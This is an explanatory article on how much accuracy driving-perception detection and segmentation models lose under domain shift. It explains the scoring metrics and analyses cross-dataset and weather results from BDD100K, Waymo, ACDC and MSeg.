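# Domain shift in driving perception: how much accuracy detection and segmentation models lose on data unlike their training set

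## What is domain shift, and how is a driving perception model scored?

Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Automated vehicles encounter it whenever they drive in conditions their training recordings don't cover. The neural networks that identify cars, people and road surface learn from footage of certain cities, shot with certain sensors, often in fair weather, and their accuracy tends to fall on footage that differs. Researchers measure the loss by training a network on one collection of driving data, the source dataset, and testing it on another, the target dataset. They report the loss as a difference between two scores, which is easy to misread without knowing how each score is calculated.

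Perception is the part of a driving system that turns raw sensor readings into a description of the scene. Other software then uses that description to predict what other road users will do and to plan a path. In a system built this way, the planner gets no information about an object that perception misses.

The two main perception tasks here are object detection and segmentation. An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a class (car, pedestrian) and a confidence between 0 and 1. A 2D box is a rectangle in the camera image, defined by two numbers for its centre and two for its side lengths. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced a large dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo, defines a 3D box by seven numbers, three for the centre, three for length, width and height, and one for the heading. A planner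 needs 3D boxes because a 2D box gives the direction of a car but not its distance. Many 3D detectors rely on LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses and returns a cloud of 3D points. Some flatten that cloud into a bird's-eye view, a map of the scene from above, before they look for objects.

The other task, semantic segmentation, assigns a class to every pixel. It suits things that don't fit well in a box, such as road surface, sidewalk and vegetation.

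### How the scores work

Both tasks use intersection over union (IoU), which measures how well a predicted region fits a labelled one:

IoU = area of overlap ÷ combined area of the two regions

Suppose a car's labelled box is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to one side. The boxes overlap by 80 × 50 = 4,000 square pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so the IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67. The prediction counts as correct if the threshold is 0.5, but at a threshold of 0.7 it counts as two errors, a missed car and a false detection.

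In 3D, IoU is calculated from volumes instead of areas, so errors in length, width and height multiply. A predicted box with the right centre and heading that is 12 percent too small in each dimension has an IoU of 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.77 in the bird's-eye view, but only 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.68 in 3D. At a threshold of 0.7, it counts as a correct detection in the bird's-eye view but not in 3D.

Average precision (AP) turns many such verdicts into one number. The evaluator sorts a detector's boxes by confidence and works down the list. A box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled object of the same class reaches the threshold and no earlier box has already taken that object. At each step, precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects found so far. AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

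AP = ∫₀¹ p*(r) dr, where p*(r) is the highest precision at recall r or beyond

Suppose a test set holds four cars and the detector returns five boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, the boxes are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then 0 because the detector misses the fourth car. AP is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69, or 69 in papers that multiply by 100. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over the classes.

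AP is computed from a single ranking of all the boxes in a test set, not averaged over images, so the AP of a set that mixes day and night images is not the mean of its day AP and night AP. Deshmukh, Hambarde and Proença (2026) note in *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, a survey of detection across domains, that a gain in one part of a detector can hide a failure in another.

Two AP scores are comparable only if they use the same matching rule, and in driving research they often do not. Sun and colleagues require an IoU of 0.7 for vehicles and 0.5 for pedestrians. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *BDD100K*, score 2D boxes by the convention of COCO, a general image dataset, which averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, match boxes by the distance between the box's centre and the object's centre on the ground instead of by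 IoU, and average AP over limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. They argue that a pedestrian's footprint is so small that a slight position error brings the IoU to zero, which makes camera-only detectors hard to compare. However, a box of quite the wrong size can still match under their rule, so a loss that is large under one convention may nearly vanish under another.

Even within one scoring convention, a model's score depends on what the evaluator counts. Sun and colleagues tested a baseline LiDAR detector on the easier of their two difficulty levels. Its vehicle AP was 80.1 in the bird's-eye view and 63.3 in 3D. The 3D score was 82.3 for vehicles within 30 metres of the car carrying the LiDAR and 35.7 for those beyond 50 metres.

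Segmentation is simpler to score. For each class the evaluator counts pixels over the whole test set:

IoU = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of pixels correctly labeled with the class, FP the number wrongly labeled with it, and FN the number that belong to the class but are not labeled with it. The mIoU is the mean IoU over classes. Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016), in *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, average over 19 classes, so fences count as much as road. A fall in mIoU can therefore come almost entirely from small or rare classes. Within a class, nearby objects count more than distant ones, because one bus close to the camera covers more pixels than a row of buses far away. Cordts and colleagues also tested a baseline that ignores the image and assigns each pixel position its most common training label, and it scored about 10 percent.

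### Why an ordinary test set is not enough

Researchers usually test a model on data they set aside before training. If the split is random, the training and test images come from the same distribution, and the score on the test images, called the in-distribution score, estimates how the model will do on more data of the same kind. It doesn't measure how the model will do in another city or with another camera, however large the test set is.

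With video, a random split is misleading. At ten frames a second, a test image may have a near-copy in the training set from a tenth of a second away, so a model can score well by memorizing. Dataset builders therefore split by recording. Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun, who introduced the KITTI benchmark in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, kept every driving sequence entirely in either training or test. Cordts and colleagues kept whole cities together, and Sun and colleagues took their test scenes from a separate area. These rules keep near-copies out of the test set, and the last two also test some generalization to new streets. But the test and training data still share recording vehicles, sensors and annotators, and usually a country. Cordts and colleagues also balanced their splits by city size, region and season so that each would represent the whole dataset.

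An out-of-distribution score is measured on data that the source does not represent, either from another dataset or from conditions absent in training. If the model has not trained on any target data, the test measures zero-shot transfer.

Such tests were rare in computer vision when Torralba and Efros (2011) drew attention to the problem in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They showed that datasets meant to sample the same visual world each had recognizable characteristics. They took 1,000 images from each of twelve popular datasets and trained a simple classifier to tell which dataset an image came from. It was right 39 percent of the time, against 8 percent by chance. They suspected that the datasets merely held different subjects, so they repeated the test on cropped pictures of cars from five of them. The classifier was still right 61 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance.

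They then trained car and person recognizers on each of six datasets and tested each recognizer on all six. For deciding whether an image contained a car, the average AP was 53.4 when the training and test data came from the same dataset and 27.5 when they did not. They suggested four causes: collectors choose certain kinds of scene, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, labellers disagree about categories, and each dataset contains only a small sample of what is not a car. The last of these, which they call negative set bias, also applies to driving. A network trained only on images with kerbs and sidewalks has not been trained to reject a flat strip of mud beside the asphalt.

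Torralba and Efros also found that reaching the same AP on cars in the PASCAL benchmark took roughly four times as many training examples from the LabelMe dataset as from PASCAL itself. On the paper's web page, they later listed a few other studies that had tested across datasets. A year after their paper, Geiger and colleagues reported that the top-ranked methods on laboratory images, for tasks such as estimating depth from two cameras, did worse than average on street recordings.

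### Four reasons for a lower score

Deshmukh and colleagues describe a domain by its distribution of inputs, P(X), and a task by the distribution of labels given an input, P(Y|X). Domain shift means that at least one of these distributions differs between source and target. Asking what concretely has changed is more useful for interpreting driving results.

Darkness, rain, a new camera or a new LiDAR can change the distribution of inputs, P(X), without changing what counts as a car. This is called covariate shift. For example, Yu and colleagues report that a network trained only on Cityscapes, which mostly shows German streets, failed to recognize American highway signs and labelled patches of sky as building.

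Objects may also differ in frequency or size, even where each one looks familiar. Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *IDD*, found a far higher share of motorcycles on Indian roads than in Cityscapes, many with several riders. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, note that the best-selling vehicle in the United States is about a metre longer than the one in Germany. A detector learns typical sizes and frequencies along with appearance, and applies them in places where they are wrong.

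Annotators of different datasets may also have followed different rules. Waymo's dataset alone contains two kinds of 2D box, hand-drawn ones that fit tightly in the image and projections of the 3D boxes, which include hidden parts of the object. If a van hides half of a car, a box around the visible half and a box around the whole car have an IoU of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.7, a detector that follows one rule perfectly fails under the other, even though it has located the car. To limit this kind of mismatch, Varma and colleagues had their annotators first relabel Cityscapes images until their agreement with the original labels exceeded 95 percent.

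Finally, the target may be harder for any model, including one trained on it. Varma and colleagues trained and tested the same network on each of four datasets in turn, and it did worst on BDD100K, the American dataset of Yu and colleagues. Varma's group attributes this to night scenes, reflections on the inside of the windscreen and raindrops on the glass. With LiDAR, the sensor may be the cause. A nuScenes frame has about 34,000 points and a Waymo frame about 177,000, so a distant car in nuScenes may consist of only a handful of points.

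Deshmukh and colleagues list five structural causes of domain shift, which cover the first three of these reasons. Difficulty is rightly not among them, because it is a property of the target alone and would remain if source and target were identical. It still lowers the score, so ignoring it in a comparison means attributing the effect of darkness, for example, to domain shift.

### The drop and the gap to the local model

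Write S(A → B) for the score of a model that trained on dataset A and faces test data from B. Papers report the loss in two ways:

drop = S(source → source) − S(source → target)

gap to the local model = S(target → target) − S(source → target)

The local model is the same kind of model, trained on the target's own data. Papers often call it the "oracle", but a model with broader training data can beat it, so its score is not an upper limit.

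Subtracting one formula from the other removes the transferred score:

drop − gap = S(source → source) − S(target → target)

The drop and the gap differ by how much lower a model trained and tested on the target scores than one trained and tested on the source. Suppose a detector has an AP of 80 in the country where it was trained and 55 in a new country, where a locally trained model reaches 65. The drop is 25 points and the gap is 10. Training that detector design on the same amount of local data would not recover the other 15 points.

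The drop alone can also hide a failure to transfer, as results from Torralba and Efros show. Their person recognizer trained on PASCAL had an AP of 20.7 on PASCAL and 48.3 on Caltech-101, a collection of tidy pictures with a single object in the centre. The drop was minus 27.6 points, but a recognizer trained on Caltech-101 scored 99.6 there, so the gap to the local model was 51.3 points.

The drop measures how far a published benchmark result overstates the same model's accuracy elsewhere. The gap is closer to the effect of domain shift itself and indicates how much accuracy could be gained by training on local labels. However, the gap still includes any loss from different labelling rules, and it depends on how much target data the local model had, since a small target dataset produces a weak local model and makes the gap look smaller. Measuring the gap also requires labels from the target,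 which a company entering a new city does not yet have.

Some papers give the drop as a percentage of the model's score on data like its training set. The fall from 53.4 to 27.5 in the car test above is 26 points, or 48 percent.

### The main datasets

Much of the public evidence rests on seven datasets. The figures below come from the papers that introduced them, except for Mapillary Vistas, a collection of user-uploaded street-level photographs. Its figures come from comparisons by Caesar and colleagues and Varma and colleagues.

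| Dataset | Place | Sensors | Labelled size | Weather and hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Karlsruhe, Germany, and surroundings | 4 cameras facing forward, one 64-beam LiDAR | 14,999 images with LiDAR scans, for detection | Clear, daytime |
| Cityscapes | 50 cities, mostly German | Stereo camera behind the windscreen | 5,000 finely and 20,000 coarsely labelled images | Spring to autumn, no heavy rain or snow, no night |
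| Mapillary Vistas | Worldwide | Many cameras, including phones | 25,000 images | Varied, with rain and night |
| BDD100K | United States, including New York and the San Francisco Bay Area | Dashboard cameras | 100,000 images for detection, 10,000 for segmentation | Varied, with rain and snow; about half by night |
| IDD | Bangalore and Hyderabad, India, with outskirts | Forward camera of a stereo pair | 10,004 images from 182 drives | Midday, dawn and dusk; cloud, dust and smog |
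| nuScenes | Boston and Singapore | 6 cameras, one 32-beam LiDAR, 5 radars | 1,000 scenes of 20 s, 40,000 labelled frames | 19.4% rain, 11.6% night |
| Waymo Open Dataset | San Francisco, Phoenix and Mountain View | 5 cameras, 5 LiDARs | 1,150 scenes of 20 s, 230,000 labelled LiDAR frames | Mostly day, about a tenth night, some dawn and rain |

BDD100K allows comparisons that the other datasets do not. It contains 100,000 clips of 40 seconds each, over a thousand hours of video, which tens of thousands of ordinary drivers uploaded from more than 50,000 rides. For detection, annotators labelled the frame at the tenth second of each clip with boxes for ten classes. For segmentation, they labelled every pixel of one image from each of 10,000 clips. Every image is also tagged with weather, type of scene and time of day, so a researcher can train on the daytime images and test on the rest while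 keeping the country and labelling rules fixed. The dataset has no LiDAR or 3D boxes, so it cannot be used to test whether a detector places a car at the right distance.

KITTI is the narrowest of the seven datasets. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues report in *Vision meets Robotics* that they recorded it on five days in September and October 2011. It was the pioneer among datasets that combine cameras with LiDAR, which is why it is so often used as a source or target. The nuScenes team picked its 1,000 scenes by hand for being interesting, favoring dense traffic, rare objects and risky situations, so scores on nuScenes do not measure performance on an average drive. The team used the same camera rig (the number, positions, directions and fields of view of the cameras) in both cities. Caesar and colleagues note that each driving dataset focuses on a particular operational design domain, meaning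 the places, roads, hours and weather in which a developer intends a vehicle to drive.

All seven are small by 2026 standards. *STELLAR* (2026) trained 3D detectors with up to 500 million parameters on more than 50 million driving examples.

Testing across datasets also requires making them compatible. Wang and colleagues converted four datasets to KITTI's file format. They also had to replace KITTI's difficulty levels, which are based on an object's height in pixels, with distance limits, because image resolution differs between datasets. For segmentation, Varma and colleagues could score only the 16 classes that Cityscapes, Mapillary Vistas, BDD100K and IDD share. Cityscapes has no auto-rickshaw label, so a Cityscapes model's score on Indian streets excludes auto-rickshaws.

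## How much accuracy is lost when only the place, the hour or the weather changes?

Tests within a single dataset give the cleanest measure of how much accuracy a model loses in darkness or a new city, because the cameras and labelling rules do not change. Such tests can measure both the drop in accuracy from the training conditions to the new ones and the gap between the model and one trained in the new conditions. In several of the best-known experiments, these two numbers differ so much that they support different conclusions.

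### Day and night, city and highway

Yu and colleagues split BDD100K by time of day and type of scene. They trained one Faster R-CNN, a detector that proposes regions likely to hold an object and then classifies each one, on 30,000 daytime images and another on 30,000 images taken at dawn, dusk or night. They did the same with city streets and all other scenes, such as highways. The scores are AP by the strict COCO convention.

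| Trained on → tested on | Score on its own kind of image | Score after the change | Local model's score | Drop | Gap to the local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day → other hours | 30.6 | 23.6 | 25.3 | 7.0 | 1.7 |
| Other hours → day | 25.3 | 25.9 | 30.6 | −0.6 | 4.7 |
| City → other scenes | 29.5 | 26.5 | 24.3 | 3.0 | −2.2 |
| Other scenes → city | 24.3 | 24.9 | 29.5 | −0.6 | 4.6 |

The day-trained detector loses 7.0 points, or 23 percent of its score, when tested on images from darker hours. A detector trained only on images from those hours scores 25.3 on them, 1.7 points higher than the day-trained one. So at most 1.7 of the 7.0 points reflect the lack of training in the dark, and the other 5.3 reflect how hard the images are for this detector with this much data.

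On daytime images, the detector trained on the darker hours scores slightly higher than it does on images from those hours, but 4.7 points lower than a detector trained on daytime images. Comparing only its own two scores would miss this loss.

Yu and colleagues conclude that there is a domain discrepancy between city and non-city scenes and a "much bigger" one between day and night. The drops fit this conclusion, at 7.0 points between day and night and 3.0 between city and non-city. But for the two detectors trained on the harder images, the gaps to the local model are practically the same, at 4.7 and 4.6 points. For the other two detectors, the day-night gap is still larger, but both gaps are small, and one is negative because the city-trained detector beats the local model on non-city scenes by 2.2 points.

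Domain shift can hardly explain why the city model beat the non-city model on non-city scenes. The likely cause is that Yu and colleagues equalized the number of images but not the number of labelled objects. They mention that highways and other non-city scenes have fewer people per image, so 30,000 city images probably contain more to learn from. A model trained on a random mix of 30,000 images from all scenes also beat the non-city model on non-city scenes, scoring 26.6. On images taken outside daylight, the random-mix model scored 26.0, again better than the model trained only on such images. These differences are a point or two, and the paper gives no spread over repeated training runs, so the smallest may be noise.

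That experiment dates from 2018, and detectors have improved considerably since. In *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026) ran nearly the same test with detectors of the YOLO family, which predict all boxes in a single pass. They trained one copy of each detector on about 28,000 daytime images from BDD100K and another on as many night images, leaving out dawn and dusk. They did this to combine the two specialists into one system, but the table gives the specialists' separate scores, as mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, for four of the eight configurations.

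| Detector (parameters) | Day-trained, by day | Day-trained, at night | Night-trained, at night | Night-trained, by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv7-tiny (6.2 million) | 46.53 | 34.92 | 43.20 | 32.62 |
| YOLOv9-S (7.1 million) | 51.15 | 40.00 | 46.28 | 38.76 |
| YOLOv9-E (57.3 million) | 59.48 | 51.23 | 53.35 | 50.28 |
| YOLOv7x (71.3 million) | 60.47 | 50.40 | 54.79 | 51.26 |

Across eight configurations, detectors trained on daytime images lose 7.3 to 11.6 points at night, or 13 to 25 percent of their daytime score. The relative loss in 2018 was 23 percent, so the newer models range from no better to losing about half as much. This comparison is loose because the 2018 test included dawn and dusk and used a stricter matching rule. Detectors trained on night images score higher at night than the day-trained ones, by 8.3 and 6.3 points for the two smallest detectors and by 2.1 to 5.0 points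 for the six larger ones. Night training recovers only a quarter of the loss for YOLOv9-E, much as in the 2018 experiment, but most of it for YOLOv7-tiny.

The loss is larger when a detector trained at night is tested by day. The gap to the local model is at least 9.2 points in every configuration, and 13.9 for YOLOv7-tiny. Pavlitska and colleagues don't explain why. Night images hide a lot of detail, so a detector trained only on them may never have had to use the texture and shape visible in daylight, but this is a guess.

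Day-trained detectors did almost as well at dawn and dusk as by day, losing at most 2.1 points. Pavlitska and colleagues class dawn and dusk images as out-of-distribution and say all models scored lower on them, but YOLOv9-E gained 1.0 point.

Training on daytime images can make a detector worse at night. *DarkDriving* (2026) provides aligned real images of the same scenes by day and night. A YOLOv11 detector with only general pretraining on COCO found cars in the night images with an AP of 31.6 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. After further training on the dataset's daytime images, its nighttime AP fell to 16.6. The streets were the same, so what the detector learned from the daytime images was apparently specific to daylight.

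### San Francisco and the suburbs

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of a change of place using the Waymo Open Dataset. They divided its scenes into San Francisco and a "suburban" half made up of Phoenix and Mountain View, each with about 400 training scenes recorded with the same design of sensor suite. They trained their baseline LiDAR detector on each half and tested it on both.

The scores are APH, a variant of 3D AP that counts a correct box for less the further its heading is from the labelled one. They include harder objects, such as those with five LiDAR points or fewer. The figures below come from the paper's table, which yields differences of 7.3 and 6.7 points for vehicles, while the paper's text gives 8.0 and 7.6.

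| Trained on → tested on | Score at home | Score after the move | Local model's score | Drop | Gap to the local model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, San Francisco → suburbs | 49.2 | 36.7 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 7.3 |
| Vehicles, suburbs → San Francisco | 44.0 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 1.5 | 6.7 |
| Pedestrians, San Francisco → suburbs | 47.6 | 19.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 | 0.7 |
| Pedestrians, suburbs → San Francisco | 20.6 | 29.7 | 47.6 | −9.1 | 17.9 |

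The vehicle rows are the best evidence in these experiments that a change of place lowers accuracy by itself. The drop depends heavily on which place is used for training and which for testing, but the gap is nearly the same either way. A detector trained elsewhere scores about 7 points (14 to 17 percent) below the local one. The two halves contain 2.9 million and 1.9 million vehicle labels, a difference too small to explain much of the gap. A detector trained on both halves scored about a point higher than the local one in each place, so adding vehicles from the other area did no harm.

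The pedestrian rows are much harder to interpret. The suburban half has 210,000 pedestrian labels, about a tenth of the San Francisco half's 2.0 million. The local suburban model therefore had far fewer pedestrians to train on than the San Francisco one, so the gap of 0.7 in the suburbs doesn't show near-perfect transfer. A detector trained on all the data reached 25.7 in the suburbs, 5.1 points better than the local one.

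The 17.9-point gap in San Francisco has the same problem in reverse, because the suburban model may simply have seen too few pedestrians in training. In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the same detector on a random tenth of all the training sequences, which would contain around 220,000 pedestrian labels. Its pedestrian APH was 27.7, against 43.0 with all the data, a loss of 15.3 points with no change of place. The comparison isn't exact, because a random tenth also has fewer scenes than the suburban half, but it suggests that a shortage of pedestrian labels could account for most of the 17.9-point gap. Sun and colleagues also suggest that the limited number of suburban pedestrians may be behind these results.

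### A task on which the shift disappears

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), which assembled a benchmark of shifts that arise in real use, considered BDD100K for inclusion and found little or no loss when the place or hour changed. The task was to predict whether each of nine categories, such as bicycles and traffic lights, appeared anywhere in an image. A network trained on New York images was right 87.9 percent of the time on other New York images and 86.9 percent of the time on California images. In the test by hour, accuracy was 87.1 percent on a mix of day and night images and 89.7 percent on images taken outside daylight.

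Koh and colleagues attribute this to the task, since it is harder to draw an accurate box around a car at night than to notice a pair of tail lights and conclude that a car is present. That explanation seems right. Plain accuracy is also a lenient score here, because a network gets full credit for every category it correctly reports as absent, and most street images have no bus or motorcycle.

But there is a second reason why the test by hour showed little difference. The network was trained on the ordinary BDD100K set, in which about half the images were not taken in daylight and many were taken at night, so the experiment did not test a model trained only on daytime images. The New York and California test avoids this problem because no place appears in both the training and test sets, and its one-point loss is a valid result for this task.

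Koh and colleagues left BDD100K out of the final benchmark because they wanted only shifts that cause a large drop. That choice makes sense for people who develop remedies, but it makes the benchmark's average loss a poor guide to how often a change of place or hour harms accuracy, since the harmless cases are in an appendix.

### Fog, night, rain and snow on the same roads

Weather is harder to isolate than the hour, because wet and dry drives usually follow different streets. BDD100K is also of little use for segmentation in bad conditions. Of its 10,000 images with pixel labels, 345 were taken at night, 213 in rain and 23 in fog, according to a manual count in *ACDC* (Sakaridis, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which also reports severe errors in those labels.

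The ACDC dataset was recorded in Switzerland by driving each route twice, once in a single adverse condition (fog, darkness, rain or snow) and once by day in clear weather. The two recordings were matched by GPS, so each adverse image has a clear partner from almost the same spot. The dataset has about 1,000 images for each condition, taken only from stretches where the condition was intense and labelled with Cityscapes' 19 classes. Annotators labelled what they could make out in the adverse image, then used the clear partner and the video to fill in the rest. Labelling an image took 3.3 hours on average.

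The scores therefore include pixels that nobody could identify from an image taken at night or in bad weather alone. Sakaridis and colleagues also used a variant of IoU that gives credit for flagging such pixels as unreadable. When they used the annotators' masks as perfect flags, the score of RefineNet, a segmentation network, rose by 8.9 points at night and 4.3 in fog, but only 1.5 in both rain and snow. This means part of the loss at night comes from information missing from the image.

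Several networks trained on Cityscapes, which has only clear daytime images, were compared with local models trained on 400 images of the condition being tested. The scores are mean intersection over union (mIoU).

| Network and training data | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2, Cityscapes | 33.5 | 30.1 | 44.5 | 40.2 |
| DeepLabv2, local | 52.2 | 45.4 | 57.6 | 56.8 |
| DeepLabv3+, Cityscapes | 45.7 | 25.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 |
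| DeepLabv3+, local | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 |
| HRNet, Cityscapes | 38.4 | 20.6 | 44.8 | 35.1 |
| HRNet, local | 70.8 | 63.2 | 72.7 | 70.2 |

Night is the worst condition for every network, and rain is the mildest for every network trained on Cityscapes. DeepLabv3+ trained on Cityscapes scores 34.2 points below the local model at night and 23 to 29 points below it in the other conditions. HRNet shows the risk of choosing a network by its score in good weather. Of the four networks compared in both settings, it scored highest (75.0) with all the adverse training images and lowest (35.3) with Cityscapes alone. Sakaridis and colleagues suspect that it has enough capacity to overfit to Cityscapes.

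These gaps are not due to weather alone, because moving from Cityscapes to ACDC also changes the camera and the country. An extended version of the paper, from 2024, adds labels for 1,503 of the clear partner images, which makes it possible to separate the effect of weather from that of camera and country.

| Network and training data | Clear images | Adverse images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv2, Cityscapes | 51.7 | 38.0 |
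| DeepLabv2, local | 62.5 | 55.3 |
| SegFormer-based network, Cityscapes | 68.4 | 56.8 |
| SegFormer-based network, local | 72.4 | 67.8 |

DeepLabv2 scored 65.1 on Cityscapes, 51.7 on ACDC's clear images and 38.0 on its adverse ones, so about half of the 27-point fall occurred without any bad weather or darkness. The local models also lose 7.2 points between the clear and adverse images, which reflects the difficulty of the adverse images. That leaves 6.5 of DeepLabv2's remaining 13.7 points due to not having trained in such conditions. The newer SegFormer-based network falls 11.6 points between the clear and adverse images, 4.6 from difficulty and 7.0 from shift.

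Even those figures for shift are probably too high, because the local models for clear weather were trained on 800 labelled images and those for adverse conditions on 1,600. On the adverse images, going from 200 to 1,600 labels raised the local DeepLabv2 from 49.3 to 55.3, about two points per doubling. If another 800 clear images had helped as much, the 6.5 points attributed to shift for DeepLabv2 would shrink to about 4.5.

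Sakaridis and colleagues mounted the camera outside the windscreen for the clear and night recordings and inside it for fog, rain and snow. The fog, rain and snow results, unlike the night results, therefore include any effect of the glass on the image.

A comparison within ACDC confirms that night is a special case. DeepLabv3+ models trained on fog, rain or snow scored 40.7, 46.0 and 38.0 at night, against 59.2 for the night-trained model. Sakaridis and colleagues report that the night-trained model did much better in the other three conditions than the models trained on those conditions did at night. Pavlitska and colleagues found the opposite between night and clear daylight, so training at night may prepare a network better for poor visibility than for good visibility.

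DeepLabv2 scores 30.1 mIoU at night when trained on Cityscapes and 45.4 when trained on the night images. Sky accounts for a quarter of that gap, more than any other class, with an IoU of 2.9 for the Cityscapes model and 75.3 for the model trained on night images, but it matters little for planning. The gap is 5.4 points for cars and 3.8 for people. Sidewalk, however, goes from 22.9 to 63.7, and confusing sidewalk with road is a serious error.

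The effect is milder for detection. Faster R-CNN, trained on Cityscapes and scored at an IoU threshold of 0.5, has a mean AP of 25.9 on the clear images and 20.8 on the adverse ones, against 30.9 and 27.7 for the local models. Its gap to the local models grows by only 1.9 points, from 5.0 to 6.9. In snow the same detector scores 29.2, higher than on the clear images as a whole. The four conditions were recorded on different routes, some easier than others, so differences in their raw scores partly reflect the routes.

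In the most recent study of weather, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors, including YOLO11 and the transformer-based DETR, on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K and tested them on ACDC's adverse images. The results therefore mix the effect of weather with the effect of changing datasets. They report losses of up to 62.9 percent at night. DETR did worst overall, keeping an average of 69 percent of its clear-weather mAP across the four conditions, and accuracy fell more for buses than for cars.

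Mahin and colleagues trained on images from American dashboard cameras and tested on images from a sports camera on Swiss roads, so their design does not isolate the effect of the environment, although they write that it does. They did not test the same detectors on ACDC's labelled clear images, which would have shown how much of the loss had nothing to do with weather, and they did not train local models. Their finding about buses is also based on few examples, 23 buses in fog and 57 at night, and the night images contain only 22 trucks. Buses and trucks each count for a quarter of the mAP, which averages four classes.

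Their 62.9 percent is far more than the 13 to 25 percent that Pavlitska and colleagues' detectors lost between day and night within BDD100K. Some of the difference must come from ACDC's deliberately harsh conditions and some from the change of dataset, but without scores on the clear images we can't tell how much comes from each.

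## How much accuracy do camera models lose on another dataset?

Moving a model to another dataset changes the country, the camera and the labelling rules all at once. The model usually loses more accuracy than it would within one dataset, and the cause is harder to identify. For segmentation, the best evidence comes from *MSeg* (Lambert, Liu and colleagues, 2021), which trained the same network separately on each of seven datasets and tested every copy on all seven.

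### One segmentation network, seven training sets

Four of the seven datasets show driving scenes. The others are COCO and ADE20K, which contain everyday photographs, and SUN RGB-D, which shows indoor rooms. Lambert and colleagues used the HRNet design throughout, resized all images to the same resolution and trained each copy until it had seen a million crops. The length of training was therefore equal, but the variety of images was not. Including validation images, Cityscapes had 3,475 images, IDD 7,974, BDD100K 8,000, Mapillary Vistas 20,000 and COCO 123,287.

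The scores below are mIoU. The last row is for a network trained on all seven datasets together, after Lambert and colleagues reconciled the datasets' labels.

| Trained on | Tested on Cityscapes | Tested on BDD100K | Tested on IDD | Tested on Mapillary Vistas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 77.5 | 44.1 | 30.1 | 22.1 |
| BDD100K | 58.1 | 63.4 | 32.3 | 23.2 |
| IDD | 48.0 | 42.4 | 64.9 | 24.6 |
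| Mapillary Vistas | 71.9 | 59.3 | 50.6 | 53.0 |
| COCO | 46.9 | 44.9 | 31.1 | 28.4 |
| All seven (MSeg) | 80.4 | 68.5 | 65.3 | 53.1 |

The Cityscapes-trained network scores 77.5 on Cityscapes and 44.1 on BDD100K, a drop of 33.4 points. The BDD100K-trained network scores 63.4 on BDD100K and 58.1 on Cityscapes, a drop of only 5.3. Compared with the network trained on the target dataset, however, the two lose almost the same amount, 19.3 points on BDD100K and 19.4 on Cityscapes, so the smaller drop doesn't show that the American training data transfers better than the German data.

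The drops differ because BDD100K is the harder test. A model trained and tested on BDD100K scores 14.1 points lower than one trained and tested on Cityscapes. This difference increases the drop from Cityscapes to BDD100K by 14.1 points and reduces the drop in the other direction by the same amount. Darkness has little to do with the gaps, since very few of the BDD100K images with pixel labels show night scenes.

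Yu and colleagues made the same comparison in 2018. The 2020 revision of their paper shows it only in pictures, but the first version gives scores for two sizes of an older network, the dilated residual network (DRN). When trained on Cityscapes, the larger DRN scored 71.4 on Cityscapes and 37.9 on BDD100K. When trained on BDD100K, it scored 55.2 on BDD100K and 45.9 on Cityscapes.

| Network | Cityscapes → BDD100K: drop | Cityscapes → BDD100K: gap | BDD100K → Cityscapes: drop | BDD100K → Cityscapes: gap |
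|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRN-D-22 (2018) | 37.2 | 22.4 | 12.3 | 27.1 |
| DRN-D-38 (2018) | 33.5 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 25.5 |
| HRNet (2021) | 33.4 | 19.3 | 5.3 | 19.4 |

So the near-equal gaps of 2021 are partly coincidence. In 2018 the networks trained on BDD100K were further behind those trained on the test dataset, perhaps because BDD100K then had only 3,683 labelled training images for segmentation. HRNet scored 6 to 12 points higher than the larger DRN in all four tests, but the drop from Cityscapes to BDD100K was the same to a tenth of a point. So close a match means little because the two studies used different BDD100K test images, but the drop did not visibly shrink as networks improved over those three years.

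Accuracy drops even on road, the most basic class. On BDD100K, DRN-D-38 reached a road IoU of 79.9 when trained on Cityscapes and 95.3 when trained on BDD100K. The smaller DRN-D-22 reached 60.0 and 94.4, respectively. Yu and colleagues suspect that the Cityscapes-trained networks overfitted to the bonnet of the car that recorded the dataset and so mislabel the bottom of images from other cars.

Yu and colleagues also report that networks trained on BDD100K do better on Cityscapes than networks trained on Cityscapes itself for bicycles and trucks. This is probably an error in their table. The DRN-D-22 row has 80.6 for bicycles and 24.8 for cars, which looks as if some classes were swapped. A swap would not change the mean.

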